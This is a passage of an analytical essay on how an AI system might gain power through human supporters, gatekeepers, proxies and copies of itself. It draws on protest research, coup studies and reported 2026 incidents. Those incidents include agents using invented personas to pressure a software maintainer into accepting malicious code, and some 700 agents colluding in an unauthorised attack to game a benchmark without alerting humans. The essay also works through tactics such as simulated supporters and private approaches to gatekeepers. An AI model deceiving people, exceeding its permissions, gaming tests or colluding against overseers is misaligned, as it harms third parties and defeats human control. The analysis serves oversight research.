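Clubic estimated the figure of 800,000 by taking 0.1 percent of 800 million users. The petition's signatures equal about 3 percent of that estimate, though some signatories may not have been daily users. The vigil on 28 February drew roughly one person for every 800 signatures. Most supporters lived far from San Francisco, and Wu found posts in 38 languages, so the turnout understates their commitment. Local causes can also struggle to draw a crowd. About 100 people came to the same building days later to protest against OpenAI's deal with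 the Pentagon, according to *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026) on a photographer's website, thomashunter.name.

A small group did much of the online posting. Wu collected 61,846 original posts, nearly ten per account. An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covered 1,482 English-language posts by only 381 accounts from the first protest in August 2025.

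These posts give some idea of why people joined. Wu used an AI model to sort them and found that about 40 percent gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37 percent cited trust or their relationship with the model, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. Lai found that complaints about losing the choice of model often appeared alongside the language of rights and consent, which suggests how a private loss can become a shared grievance. Lai presents this link only as an association, but the movement's press release cited the study as proof that the revolt was "mathematically predictable".

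The two outcomes seem to differ largely because customers had less leverage the second time. GPT-4o was the default model until OpenAI removed it in August 2025, and restoring it could calm a large number of angry customers. By January, most people had moved to newer models, so OpenAI had less to fear from cancellations. The campaigners call the 0.1 percent figure misleading because free users could not choose GPT-4o. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that more people were threatening to cancel.

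OpenAI also had reasons to retire the model. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and some of the cases involved people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length. Seven more lawsuits, filed in November, alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions.

The campaign also failed to win over OpenAI's staff, whose role would have been equivalent to that of the Belgrade police. One employee wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". According to the #keep4o movement, another advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" to be held on a San Francisco beach the day the model was retired. The campaigners mostly didn't know the employees whose help they needed, and some employees found them ridiculous.

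Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February and then declined, but the movement continued. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group called on OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. Supporters published another proposal in October. 量子位 reports that their demands have shrunk from bringing the model back to preserving it, and that OpenAI has not responded. Anthropic, a rival developer, had already promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

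Some users have given up on OpenAI and made their own imitations of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Developers can still use versions of the original through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company plans to remove them on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, 2026, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*).

Other users have copied the tactic. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes, a petition called *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked the company to keep one of the modes and all nine original voices.

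### Whether GPT-4o played any part

GPT-4o helped create its supporters, in that they liked how it talked. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen without anyone planning it: a company trains a model that people enjoy, some of them become attached to it, and they protest when the company retires it.

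Learning about GPT-4o's flattery did not deter the protesters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model praise almost anything users told it, and publicly explained why. The protests followed four months later. The #keep4o movement rejects the description of the model as excessively flattering and says that many disabled and neurodivergent people rely on it.

Adele Lopez's September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* raises the possibility of something more deliberate. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a distinct persona. Many started projects that the persona had encouraged. They posted prompts meant to awaken similar personas in other people's chatbots, saved files that would let a persona continue on another model, or campaigned for AI rights. According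 to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30 percent of cases led to a project. Some accounts eventually posted little except AI-written text, and one user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, Lopez thought the model had found a successful tactic by luck. Lopez later became less sure, but warns that even if it was luck, future models will know that the tactic works.

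These personas are the closest thing to an AI recruiting people for its own benefit, but the evidence is limited. One person chose the cases by looking for strange behaviour on public accounts, so they cannot show how common it was. A reader who replied to the essay suggested that users may have acted from misguided altruism, believing they were helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make it unnecessary to compare the AI to a parasite. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but thought the personas had also encouraged users to feel specially important. The attachment could also end abruptly. Users who recovered had most often caught the persona in a lie too blatant to ignore.

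GPT-4o could have organised the campaign only by pushing users in many separate conversations towards keeping the model running. Neither Wu nor Lai reports any sign of this, but they studied public posts, not private chats, so they might well have missed it. OpenAI would be better able to find out.

There is also weak evidence for the opposite. The #keep4o movement complains that after the retirement announcement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is right, GPT-4o was arguing against its own supporters during its last weeks in ChatGPT. An AI that depends on its developer's servers can be unable to lead even a devoted following, because the developer can change what it tells them.

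The simplest explanation is that people objected to losing something they liked and used every day. On present evidence, they formed a movement in support of the AI without it asking them to.

### Entrenchment without intent

AI persuasion could also change politics without any AI having political aims. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagines software that produces the most convincing arguments for any worldview it is given. Political and religious groups would use such tools to win converts and to strengthen the beliefs of their own members, many of whom would welcome the help. People would then be less likely to leave their ideology and would find it harder to settle disagreements by argument, even if nobody intended this.

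Kokotajlo labelled the post as speculation and did not predict mass insanity. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, leaving public reasoning somewhat but not dramatically worse.

One reader questioned whether AI was essential to the argument, since some values have always spread more easily than others, and any large change in technology or education can alter which ones do. For this reader, the important question was whether persuasion improves faster than people's other abilities. They also doubted that persuasion tools could spread an aim that few people find appealing, because groups with more attractive aims would have the tools too. Another reader thought that a decline in public debate would make other disasters more likely but would not itself be an AI takeover.

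If every movement had persuasive AI, an open campaign to give an AI system power would compete with causes that people liked better. Entrenchment would help the campaign keep any followers it had, but would also make everyone else harder to convert. It is uncertain how strong the entrenchment would be. In experiments so far, most of the effect of a single conversation was gone within ten months, though a tool that someone used every day might work differently.

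### Simulated supporters

A challenger with too few real supporters could create simulated supporters, which are AI-run accounts or personas that pass for independent people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows why even one simulated supporter might affect whether a movement forms.

In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be taking part before they will join. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a protest alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 take part.

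If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two protesters, so the protest would end with one. An observer might think the first crowd was furious and the second was content, even though they differ only in one person's threshold.

A single simulated supporter would restart the second protest. The first person and the simulated supporter make two, so both people with a threshold of 2 join. That brings the apparent total to four, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4 to join, and so on until all 100 people have joined.

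The fake is needed only until the two people with a threshold of 2 have joined. Each of them can then see two real protesters, the person who started and the other new arrival, so neither would have a reason to leave if someone exposed the fake. The three of them would also be enough to bring in the next person. If someone exposed the fake before the two joined, they would stay out.

People in real crowds don't all see the same thing, and they care more about what their friends are doing than about how many people are taking part. Most groups will have larger gaps in their thresholds than the group in the model, and some contain nobody who would act first. The model therefore supports only the claim that a false impression of numbers could tip people into acting when many are nearly ready to. It could do little to move a population that is mostly unwilling.

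Suppose people assume that half of the participants they can see are fake. The original crowd turned out in full without any fakes, but now the person with a threshold of 1 counts the first protester as half a person and stays out, and so does everyone else. A challenger would need 99 fakes to bring out all 100 people. The last person to join would then see 99 real protesters and 99 fake ones and count half of them, which gives 99 and just meets that person's threshold.

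An AI could easily run 99 fake accounts, but more fakes would give people more reason to be suspicious. If people could accurately estimate the proportion of fakes, they could work out how many supporters were real, and the fakes would achieve nothing. Widespread faking could also hurt movements that never used it, because people would give less weight to their real supporters.

There is some evidence that AI personas can pass as people online. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a victim of sexual assault. The researchers reported that nobody on the forum had said they suspected the comments were AI-written. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April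 2025, users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish the study.

Those accounts argued with individuals and did not pretend to be a movement. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about groups of AI personas that keep consistent identities, coordinate with each other and join real online communities. Such a group could create "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people hold the same view. The paper argues that this is becoming feasible but does not measure how well an actual swarm works. It proposes better detection of coordinated accounts and ways for users to prove that they are human.

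Even undetected personas would be useful only where people judge the number of supporters on a screen. Chenoweth's person at the window is looking at the street, where simulated supporters cannot march. They also cannot befriend soldiers or walk out of jobs at a power station. Their best use would be before an event, to convince real people that others are coming. The Sudanese government's invented protest worked this way, but a challenger that copied it would need enough real people to turn up. If only a few did, they would be almost alone in front of the police and unlikely to believe the next announcement.

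## Winning over the people and machines that enforce control

A movement can fill the streets and still lose if the army keeps obeying orders, as Burma's army did in 1988. An AI challenger would similarly need some of the people and systems that can shut it down to refuse their orders, or at least hesitate. There may be few enough of them that it could approach each one directly, without a mass movement.

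### When soldiers stop obeying

Ties to protesters can make soldiers hesitate, as the Belgrade police did, but ties to one another can keep soldiers in the ranks. In *Cowards and Heroes* (2003), the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found that Union soldiers in the American Civil War were less likely to desert when the other men in their company resembled them in age, occupation and ethnicity.

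A soldier also has to consider what will happen to him. He may face a court martial or worse if he refuses an order and the government survives, or go to prison for what he did if he obeys and the government falls. He therefore has to guess who will win, and that depends largely on what other soldiers do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this problem in *Seizing Power* (2014), which covers coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and draws on interviews with people involved in Ghana's coups. He argues that most officers care less about which side wins than about being on the same side as everyone else, because they want to avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones. Singh attributes this to senior officers' greater influence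 over what other officers expect.

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that refusing an order costs a soldier 10 units if the government survives and nothing if it falls. Obeying costs him 2 units of guilt whatever happens, plus 4 units of punishment if the government falls. If *p* is the chance that the government survives, he does better by refusing when:

10*p* < 2 + 4(1 − *p*)

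This is true when *p* is below about 43 percent, so he refuses only if he thinks the government will probably fall. If he thinks his daughter may be in the crowd, his guilt might rise from 2 units to 5. He would then refuse whenever *p* was below about 64 percent, even if he expected the government to survive.

A large and varied crowd changes several of these numbers at once. It is more likely to include someone the soldier knows, and it makes the government look weaker. It also gives other soldiers the same reasons to refuse, and a government can't easily punish a whole regiment.

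The statistics broadly fit this account. In their 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that the largest nonviolent campaigns had roughly a 60 percent chance of producing defections in the security forces, well above the chance for the smallest. Jaclyn Johnson and Clayton Thyne's *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (2018), which covers 1951 to 2005, found that protests made coup attempts more likely, especially protests near the capital. But a government that already looks weak will attract both protesters and defectors, so the protests may not have caused all of these defections.

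### The gatekeepers of an AI system

A gatekeeper is a person whose decision controls access to something the challenger needs. Some AI systems also do this kind of work.

| Gatekeeper | What they control | How they could help a challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Training, permissions and monitoring | Approve wider access or ignore a warning |
| Data-centre operators | Computers and their power supply | Delay a shutdown |
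| Officials | Investigations and legal orders | Postpone an order |
| Police and military officers | Physical force | Refuse to enter a site |
| AI monitors | Alerts and automatic blocks | Fail to report what they detect |

Most of these people could help by doing nothing at the right moment.

Laboratory staff would usually be the first people a challenger would have to win over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers run their most advanced systems inside the company before anyone else can use them, and may never release some of them. An internal system may have different safeguards and wider permissions than a public version, and may be doing the company's own AI research. The paper recommends rules on which employees can use such systems, with several levels of access, and two internal bodies to supervise how the company uses them. The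 stricter these rules are, the more people a challenger would have to win over.

### Defections without a crowd

A challenger could approach an engineer privately, spend weeks on the conversation and adapt its case to that engineer's worries. It could offer money, make threats or appeal to a sense of justice. It could also lie about what it was asking for. But an engineer tricked into approving a harmful change hasn't defected, and will probably try to reverse it after learning the truth.

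The persuasion experiments offer limited guidance here, because participants risked nothing by agreeing with the AI. A gatekeeper who helped an AI might lose their career or go to prison, and many gatekeepers have training in spotting manipulation. The campaign to keep GPT-4o also won no visible support from the OpenAI employees who could have helped it.

Without a crowd, the engineer would also have no safety in numbers and no sign that the challenger was likely to win. The challenger might claim that others had already agreed, but the engineer could ask them. This check would fail if everyone relied on the same compromised source. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which officers hack the AI system that advises the rest of the military, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded.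 This is a more sophisticated version of seizing the radio station, and an AI challenger could attempt it too.

Every private approach also risks exposure. Suppose that each person approached has a 10 percent chance of helping, a 20 percent chance of reporting it, and a 70 percent chance of doing neither. If the challenger keeps going until someone helps or reports it, its chance of getting help first is:

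10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 1/3

If the AI system needs three people to help before anyone reports it, the chance falls to 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 4 percent. If only 5 percent of people would report it, that chance would be about 30 percent.

These figures are invented and assume that people decide independently, but they show why it helps to require several approvals and to make reporting easy. They also show why a challenger might prefer false identities. Someone who reported a suspicious email from a stranger might not realise that an AI had written it, and the challenger could try again under another name.

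### The maintainer who refused

AI agents have already used false identities to pressure a gatekeeper, though not to gain power. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

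In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, the agent then used invented people to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, to accept the code. The maintainer refused.

He had help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had noticed that the code was malicious and warned him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts that two of the agent's accounts argued with the student, and one claimed to have reviewed the code independently. The student understood the subject and had the evidence in front of him, but he didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and seemingly being outnumbered made him briefly doubt himself. He then tested the code safely, with help from Anthropic's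 assistant Claude, and confirmed that he had been right.

One refusal is very weak evidence of how other gatekeepers would behave. Even if 19 in 20 maintainers would give in, the first to face this kind of pressure might be the one who refused. AISI found no real-world harm but considered the margin narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A laboratory might have better defences than a small software project, but it would also be a more valuable target.

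The agent was trying to trick the maintainer into approving something he would have rejected had he understood it, so the case also doesn't show that an AI can get someone to defect. The agent's goal was to finish a hacking exercise, not to gain power or avoid being shut down.

The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to solve the challenge, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Most Mythos 5 runs still stayed within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43.

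To examine the defence that the agent thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

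Other models behaved similarly in some of these tests, but the rate seems to vary widely. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. A developer may therefore be able to make this behaviour much rarer, though a challenger with many chances would not need a high rate.

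### Working through human proxies

A challenger could also help an ambitious person into power and then rely on that person's authority. Officers would be obeying orders from a president or chief executive, so nobody would have to ask them to defect.

The argument for this route is that it may not require superhuman persuasion. Lenin and Napoleon gained control of large states with human abilities, and twentieth-century dictators could make their subjects build weapons and factories on a huge scale. An AI only slightly more persuasive than the best human politicians might therefore do the same through someone else.

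Most people who seek that kind of power fail, often through bad luck. A challenger could therefore back several proxies and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also wait for an opportunity. Lenin failed for years before the First World War created one for him, and AI itself might cause a comparable crisis through mass unemployment. The head of an AI company would be an especially useful proxy, since the company's models already write software for other organisations and talk to huge numbers of people.

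The main objection is that societies adapt and resist. A flaw in a program stays until someone fixes it, but people notice strange events, warn each other and change how they behave. Many people are always competing for power, so rivals have probably already taken or blocked the easiest routes. Generals and officials constrain even dictators. Supporters of the proxy argument reply that these defences have failed before, particularly in crises, and that a constrained dictator can still have all the power an AI would need.

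People have risen to power this way, but that is not much evidence that an AI could arrange it, because historians remember Lenin better than the many revolutionaries who failed. Backing several proxies would also increase the risk of exposure, since one proxy's confession could make people suspicious of every politician with an unusually good AI adviser.

A successful proxy might also turn on the challenger. Someone who had just taken over a country would control its police and data centres, and might not want to share power with an AI that knew how to overthrow governments. The challenger would have to remain indispensable to its proxy or keep some hold over them. It would also depend on other people obeying the proxy, because even a president can do little if the army ignores their orders.

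### When the enforcers are machines

These routes all assume that power depends on people who might refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers what would happen if that dependence ended. If AI systems and robots could do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and workers, a leader could replace all these people with machines that obeyed only him. Strikes would lose much of their force because machines could do the strikers' work. The leader would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

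The report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, and it assumes systems much more capable than those of 2025, when it was written. It argues that competition between militaries could still push governments to deploy automated forces quickly, especially in a crisis.

Human crowds would then lose their main way of causing defections. Guilt and fear of prison can lead a soldier to disobey, and even a foreign soldier brought in to suppress a protest can be horrified by his orders. A machine has no such feelings, so a crowd could not make it refuse unless its designers had given it a rule for refusing. An AI challenger with millions of human supporters would be no better off against such a force than any other movement.

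A challenger would also face AI enforcers. It could not appeal to their families or bribe them with money, but might be able to take control of them through a flaw in their software. If one company's AI had designed most military systems, many might share the same flaw.

An AI system seeking power might even have helped to build the machines that enforce control. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a company's chief executive could order AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to their successors, including ones that control weapons. An AI system that did most of a company's AI research might be able to build its own loyalties into models in the same way. The report also mentions that AI systems hiding their own aims might help a human coup leader win, then take power themselves.

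There is less evidence on whether AI enforcers would side with a challenger that just asked them to. In the July tests, AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. But all these agents had the same task, and none was assigned to guard another. An AI monitor has a different task, though a monitor built from the same model as the challenger might share some of its dispositions.

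A monitor might also fail without changing sides. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor might let a real attack continue if it accepts a model's reasoning that the victims are simulated.

### Making automated forces harder to capture

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes several ways to stop one person from controlling an automated army, and most of them would also hinder an AI challenger. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would not be enough for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because if they all relied on the same developer's models to design their weapons, those models could compromise every supplier at once.

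Rulers have long done something similar with human forces. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed where the ruler maintains armed forces outside the regular army, such as a presidential guard or militarised police. But creating a rival force can provoke a coup attempt, because officers see it as a threat. Generals in charge of machines might also resent a rival supplier, though the machines themselves presumably would not.

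Another proposal is to train military AI to follow the law, including by refusing illegal orders. This could partly replace the soldier's conscience, and the threat of execution would not deter a machine from refusing. But according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, military systems at the time only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for making sure those instructions were legal. Commanders may not trust a machine to overrule them. The law can also be least clear when it matters most, such as when a president and a court disagree about who is in charge. A leader with good AI advisers could find a plausible legal argument for almost anything.

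This proposal is also riskier against an AI challenger than against a human one. Unlike a machine that follows every order, which will help whoever gains control of its commands, a machine that judges orders for itself might refuse to help a tyrant. But a persuasive challenger could try to convince it that a shutdown order was illegal. Testing whether it would resist such arguments seems at least as important as testing its knowledge of the law.

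Governments could also divide command of automated weapons among many officers, or require several officials to approve a major order. A more speculative suggestion in the report is to ban using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then respond to an uprising, so the crowd would still have a chance of winning them over.

The report also recommends an off-switch that people control remotely and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Unlike the rules on lawful orders, the switch would leave the challenger with no machine to persuade. But whoever held it would become one of the most important gatekeepers in the country.

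*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading power by distributing data centres and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one person to control everything. Its effect on an AI challenger would depend on whether the challenger needed to win over all of the gatekeepers or only one.

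Suppose 10 people each have an independent 10 percent chance of giving in. If the challenger needs approval from all 10, its chance is one in 10 billion. If each person instead runs a separate data centre, and the challenger needs only one of them to keep it running, its chance is about 65 percent. Adding people therefore makes the challenger's task harder when each of them can block a dangerous action, but easier when each can shelter it.

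## What copying replaces and what it does not

Winning over gatekeepers is slow, and any of them might report the attempt. An AI challenger might therefore prefer to run more copies of itself. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, and many can run at once with enough computing capacity. Nobody has to persuade a copy to join, but whether it can replace a human supporter depends on what that supporter would have done.

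### What recruits contribute

People who joined the campaigns in Serbia, South Africa and the Philippines contributed labour, skills, local access and legitimacy. Some also stopped working for the government, which weakened it.

| Contribution | Human example | Can a copy supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Volunteers who monitored the 1986 Philippine election | Yes, for work on a computer |
| Skills | Organisers who stocked up on food before South Africa's boycott | Yes, but only skills the model already has |
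| Local access | A clerk with a pass to a government ministry | Only where someone has already given the AI access |
| Legitimacy | Grandparents and mayors in the Belgrade crowd | No |
| Loss to the opponent | Police who ignored an order to fire | Only if the copy was working for the opponent |

Copies of an AI system are best at replacing labour. A few thousand copies could check the vote tallies from every polling station in a country overnight, but someone would still have to watch the ballot box in person at each station.

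Copying a model can replace recruiting skilled people only if the movement needs more of the skills the model already has. A human movement may search for months for one good programmer, while every copy of a model that writes good software will write it equally well. But copying adds no new skills, whereas a new human member might be the movement's first electrician or its first speaker of a minority language. Copies with different instructions and documents can specialise to some extent, but they will probably still share blind spots.

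A clerk at a ministry can open the building's doors and knows which colleagues are unhappy. Running another copy of an AI model doesn't provide that access or knowledge. But many organisations already let AI models work in their computer systems, and a copy there starts with whatever access the organisation has given it. One such copy might be more useful to a challenger than a thousand copies running on rented computers.

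Legitimacy is the hardest contribution to replace. The two million people at Corazón Aquino's rally were evidence of what Filipinos wanted, but a challenger with enough computing capacity could run two million copies without any public support. The copies could pose as people, but this would help the challenger only until someone discovered the deception.

### Counting copies and defectors

A defector changes the strength of both sides, and a simple model shows how much difference that makes. Suppose the challenger starts with a strength of 10 and its opponent with 100, and each copy or person contributes one unit. If the challenger relies on copies alone, it needs 90 of them to draw level:

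10 + 90 = 100

If it relies on people who leave the opponent and join it, it needs only 45:

10 + 45 = 100 − 45

A recruit who was working for neither side counts once, like a copy. So does someone who stops working for the opponent but doesn't join the challenger, as the Belgrade police did.

Copies need computers to run on, so the challenger may be unable to reach 90. Suppose it has capacity for only 40, which caps its strength at 50 before anyone changes sides. It then still needs 25 defectors:

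50 + 25 = 100 − 25

Every two copies it can add save it one defector.

Matching its opponent's strength may not be enough for the challenger to win. If it needs twice that strength, it must have 190 copies or about 63 defectors, so each defector is then worth three copies.

The opponent can also run copies. If it adds 50 copies, a challenger limited to 50 copies needs 50 defectors instead of 25. Developers and governments would normally control far more computing capacity than an escaped AI system, so a race to add copies would probably favour them.

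The challenger could do better by taking what its opponent already uses. A captured data centre counts twice in the model, because the challenger gains the computers and the opponent loses the work they were doing. AI workers who defect also count twice. If thousands of copies of a model are doing a developer's research and they all defect, the developer loses its workforce just as the challenger gains one.

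Individual people and copies differ in how much they can contribute. One engineer who can prevent a shutdown may be more useful than all the copies together, and the ten-thousandth copy may have nothing useful to do. The value of the copies also depends heavily on whether they would act together, which thousands of people rarely manage in secret.

### Why a large conspiracy of copies might hold

A plot that involves hundreds of people will probably fail because somebody talks. Suppose each of 700 plotters independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is:

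0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

That is less than one in a thousand.

AI systems may not have this problem, because they are much more alike than people are. Each human brain develops from its own genes and experiences, whereas a developer trains a few models at great expense and runs many copies of each. The AI systems that write a company's code, guard its network and help train its next model may therefore all come from the same few models. If one of them tends to work against the company, the others may well do so too. If 700 copies would all make the same decision, the plot has in effect only one member, so the chance that nobody reports it is 99 percent. With five different models, it would be about 95 percent.

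The argument extends to several companies. If the AI systems inside each company had already united, only a handful of parties would need to agree, and people often reach agreements of that size. One party might prefer to make a deal with humans and expose the rest. But if all the AI systems then accused each other of plotting, people might not know which to believe. An AI that could expose the plot might therefore expect a better deal from the other plotters than from humans.

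The plotters wouldn't have to agree on everything. Cortés fought other Spaniards while conquering the Aztec Empire, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards during the conquest of Peru. Both conquests still succeeded. But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, so his case is at least as good an argument for recruiting allies.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that copies of the same model will make the same decision. A 1 percent chance of reporting could mean a 1 percent chance that the model is the kind that reports plots, in which case either all 700 copies report the plot or none do. It could also mean that the model reports plots in 1 percent of the situations it encounters, in which case 700 copies in different situations are about as likely to expose the plot as 700 people.

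A copy's behaviour depends on its instructions, on what it has read, and partly on chance. In AISI's July 2026 test, most copies of Mythos 5 stayed within the rules and some did not, although they all had the same challenge. Copies with different jobs would presumably differ more, because a copy guarding a network has different instructions and information from one trying to break into it.

### The agents that found each other

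Another incident that month gives a better idea of how united copies are in practice. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

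About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of HPIM ("highly persistent internal model"), a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The hundreds of participants therefore came from one developer and essentially two models, which broadly fits the argument from similarity. A less persistent model than HPIM might not have gone so far. The incident also doesn't show whether AI systems from rival developers would cooperate.

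Sol agents may have been less likely to take part. A search for agents that had used the main message board returned 1,196 transcripts, of which 122 (about 10 percent) came from Sol. If Sol supplied only 5 percent of the attackers, roughly three in ten of its agents joined, compared with about six in ten for HPIM. But METR doesn't make this comparison, the percentages are rough, and many of the Sol agents may not have been running when they could have joined.

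METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 500 agents on the board did not join, but at most about 50 of them had been there that long, so the total may overstate how much dissent there was.

METR gives no full account of the other 450 or so agents. The board had been active for more than two days when the attack began, so some of them had probably stopped running by then. Others may have arrived too late. One agent clearly refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another was worried enough to avoid rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but otherwise carried on.

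### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they were looking for a way to cheat and hoped to find information about how the benchmark scored them. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found this motive in 97 of them. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group, and 25 had received an assignment from another agent. People with a common problem also cooperate, so the agents may have cooperated as much because of their situation as because they shared a model. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain some of the cooperation.

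The agents also influenced each other. The share taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours of the first real success. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles Granovetter's crowd, in which people join because others already have. The 700 decisions were not independent, so an early refusal or two might have made a difference. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

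In some ways the agents cooperated better than people usually do. Human movements struggle with free-riding, in which people leave the work and the risk to others but still share the benefits. METR did not notice any free-riding among the agents. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn from the result. The agents also immediately understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

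This willingness had limits, even among copies. Coordinators assigned some agents to recruit volunteers for the risky experiments, and the recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left, which had less to lose. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that had proposed a different kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before the end because it thought the risk to its score was too high.

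Sharing a model didn't prevent conflict or confusion either. Agents ignored requests to wait, and some interfered with each other's work. One accidentally posted under another's name. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so others could check who wrote a message. However, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents' similarity may also have helped a mistake spread. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get round that check. OpenAI had never switched it on, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. A more varied group might have questioned the assumption sooner, though people can also spend years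 working from a shared mistake.

The argument from similarity holds up fairly well on secrecy. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some saw no easy way to report, and others thought it wasn't their job. Still, 1,200 agents are too few to rule out rare whistleblowers. If each agent had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting the others, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 1,200 did. At that rate, 10,000 agents would produce about 25 reports.

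The group also accomplished things that METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. A developer that tested copies only one at a time would miss dangers that arise when they interact. It might also assume that a failure in one copy was a rare accident, when all of them had the same fault. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers work out what each part of an AI system could do by itself, and then what the parts could do by interacting.

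### When one copy comes under suspicion

The similarity between copies could hold a conspiracy together, but it also makes the conspiracy easier to break up. A developer that catches one copy has reason to distrust every other copy of that model, whereas police who catch one member of a human movement learn little about the rest, who may be innocent or have quite different plans. Unlike police with a human suspect, the developer can also run the model thousands of times in simulated situations to find out what triggers the behaviour, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after the AISI incident.

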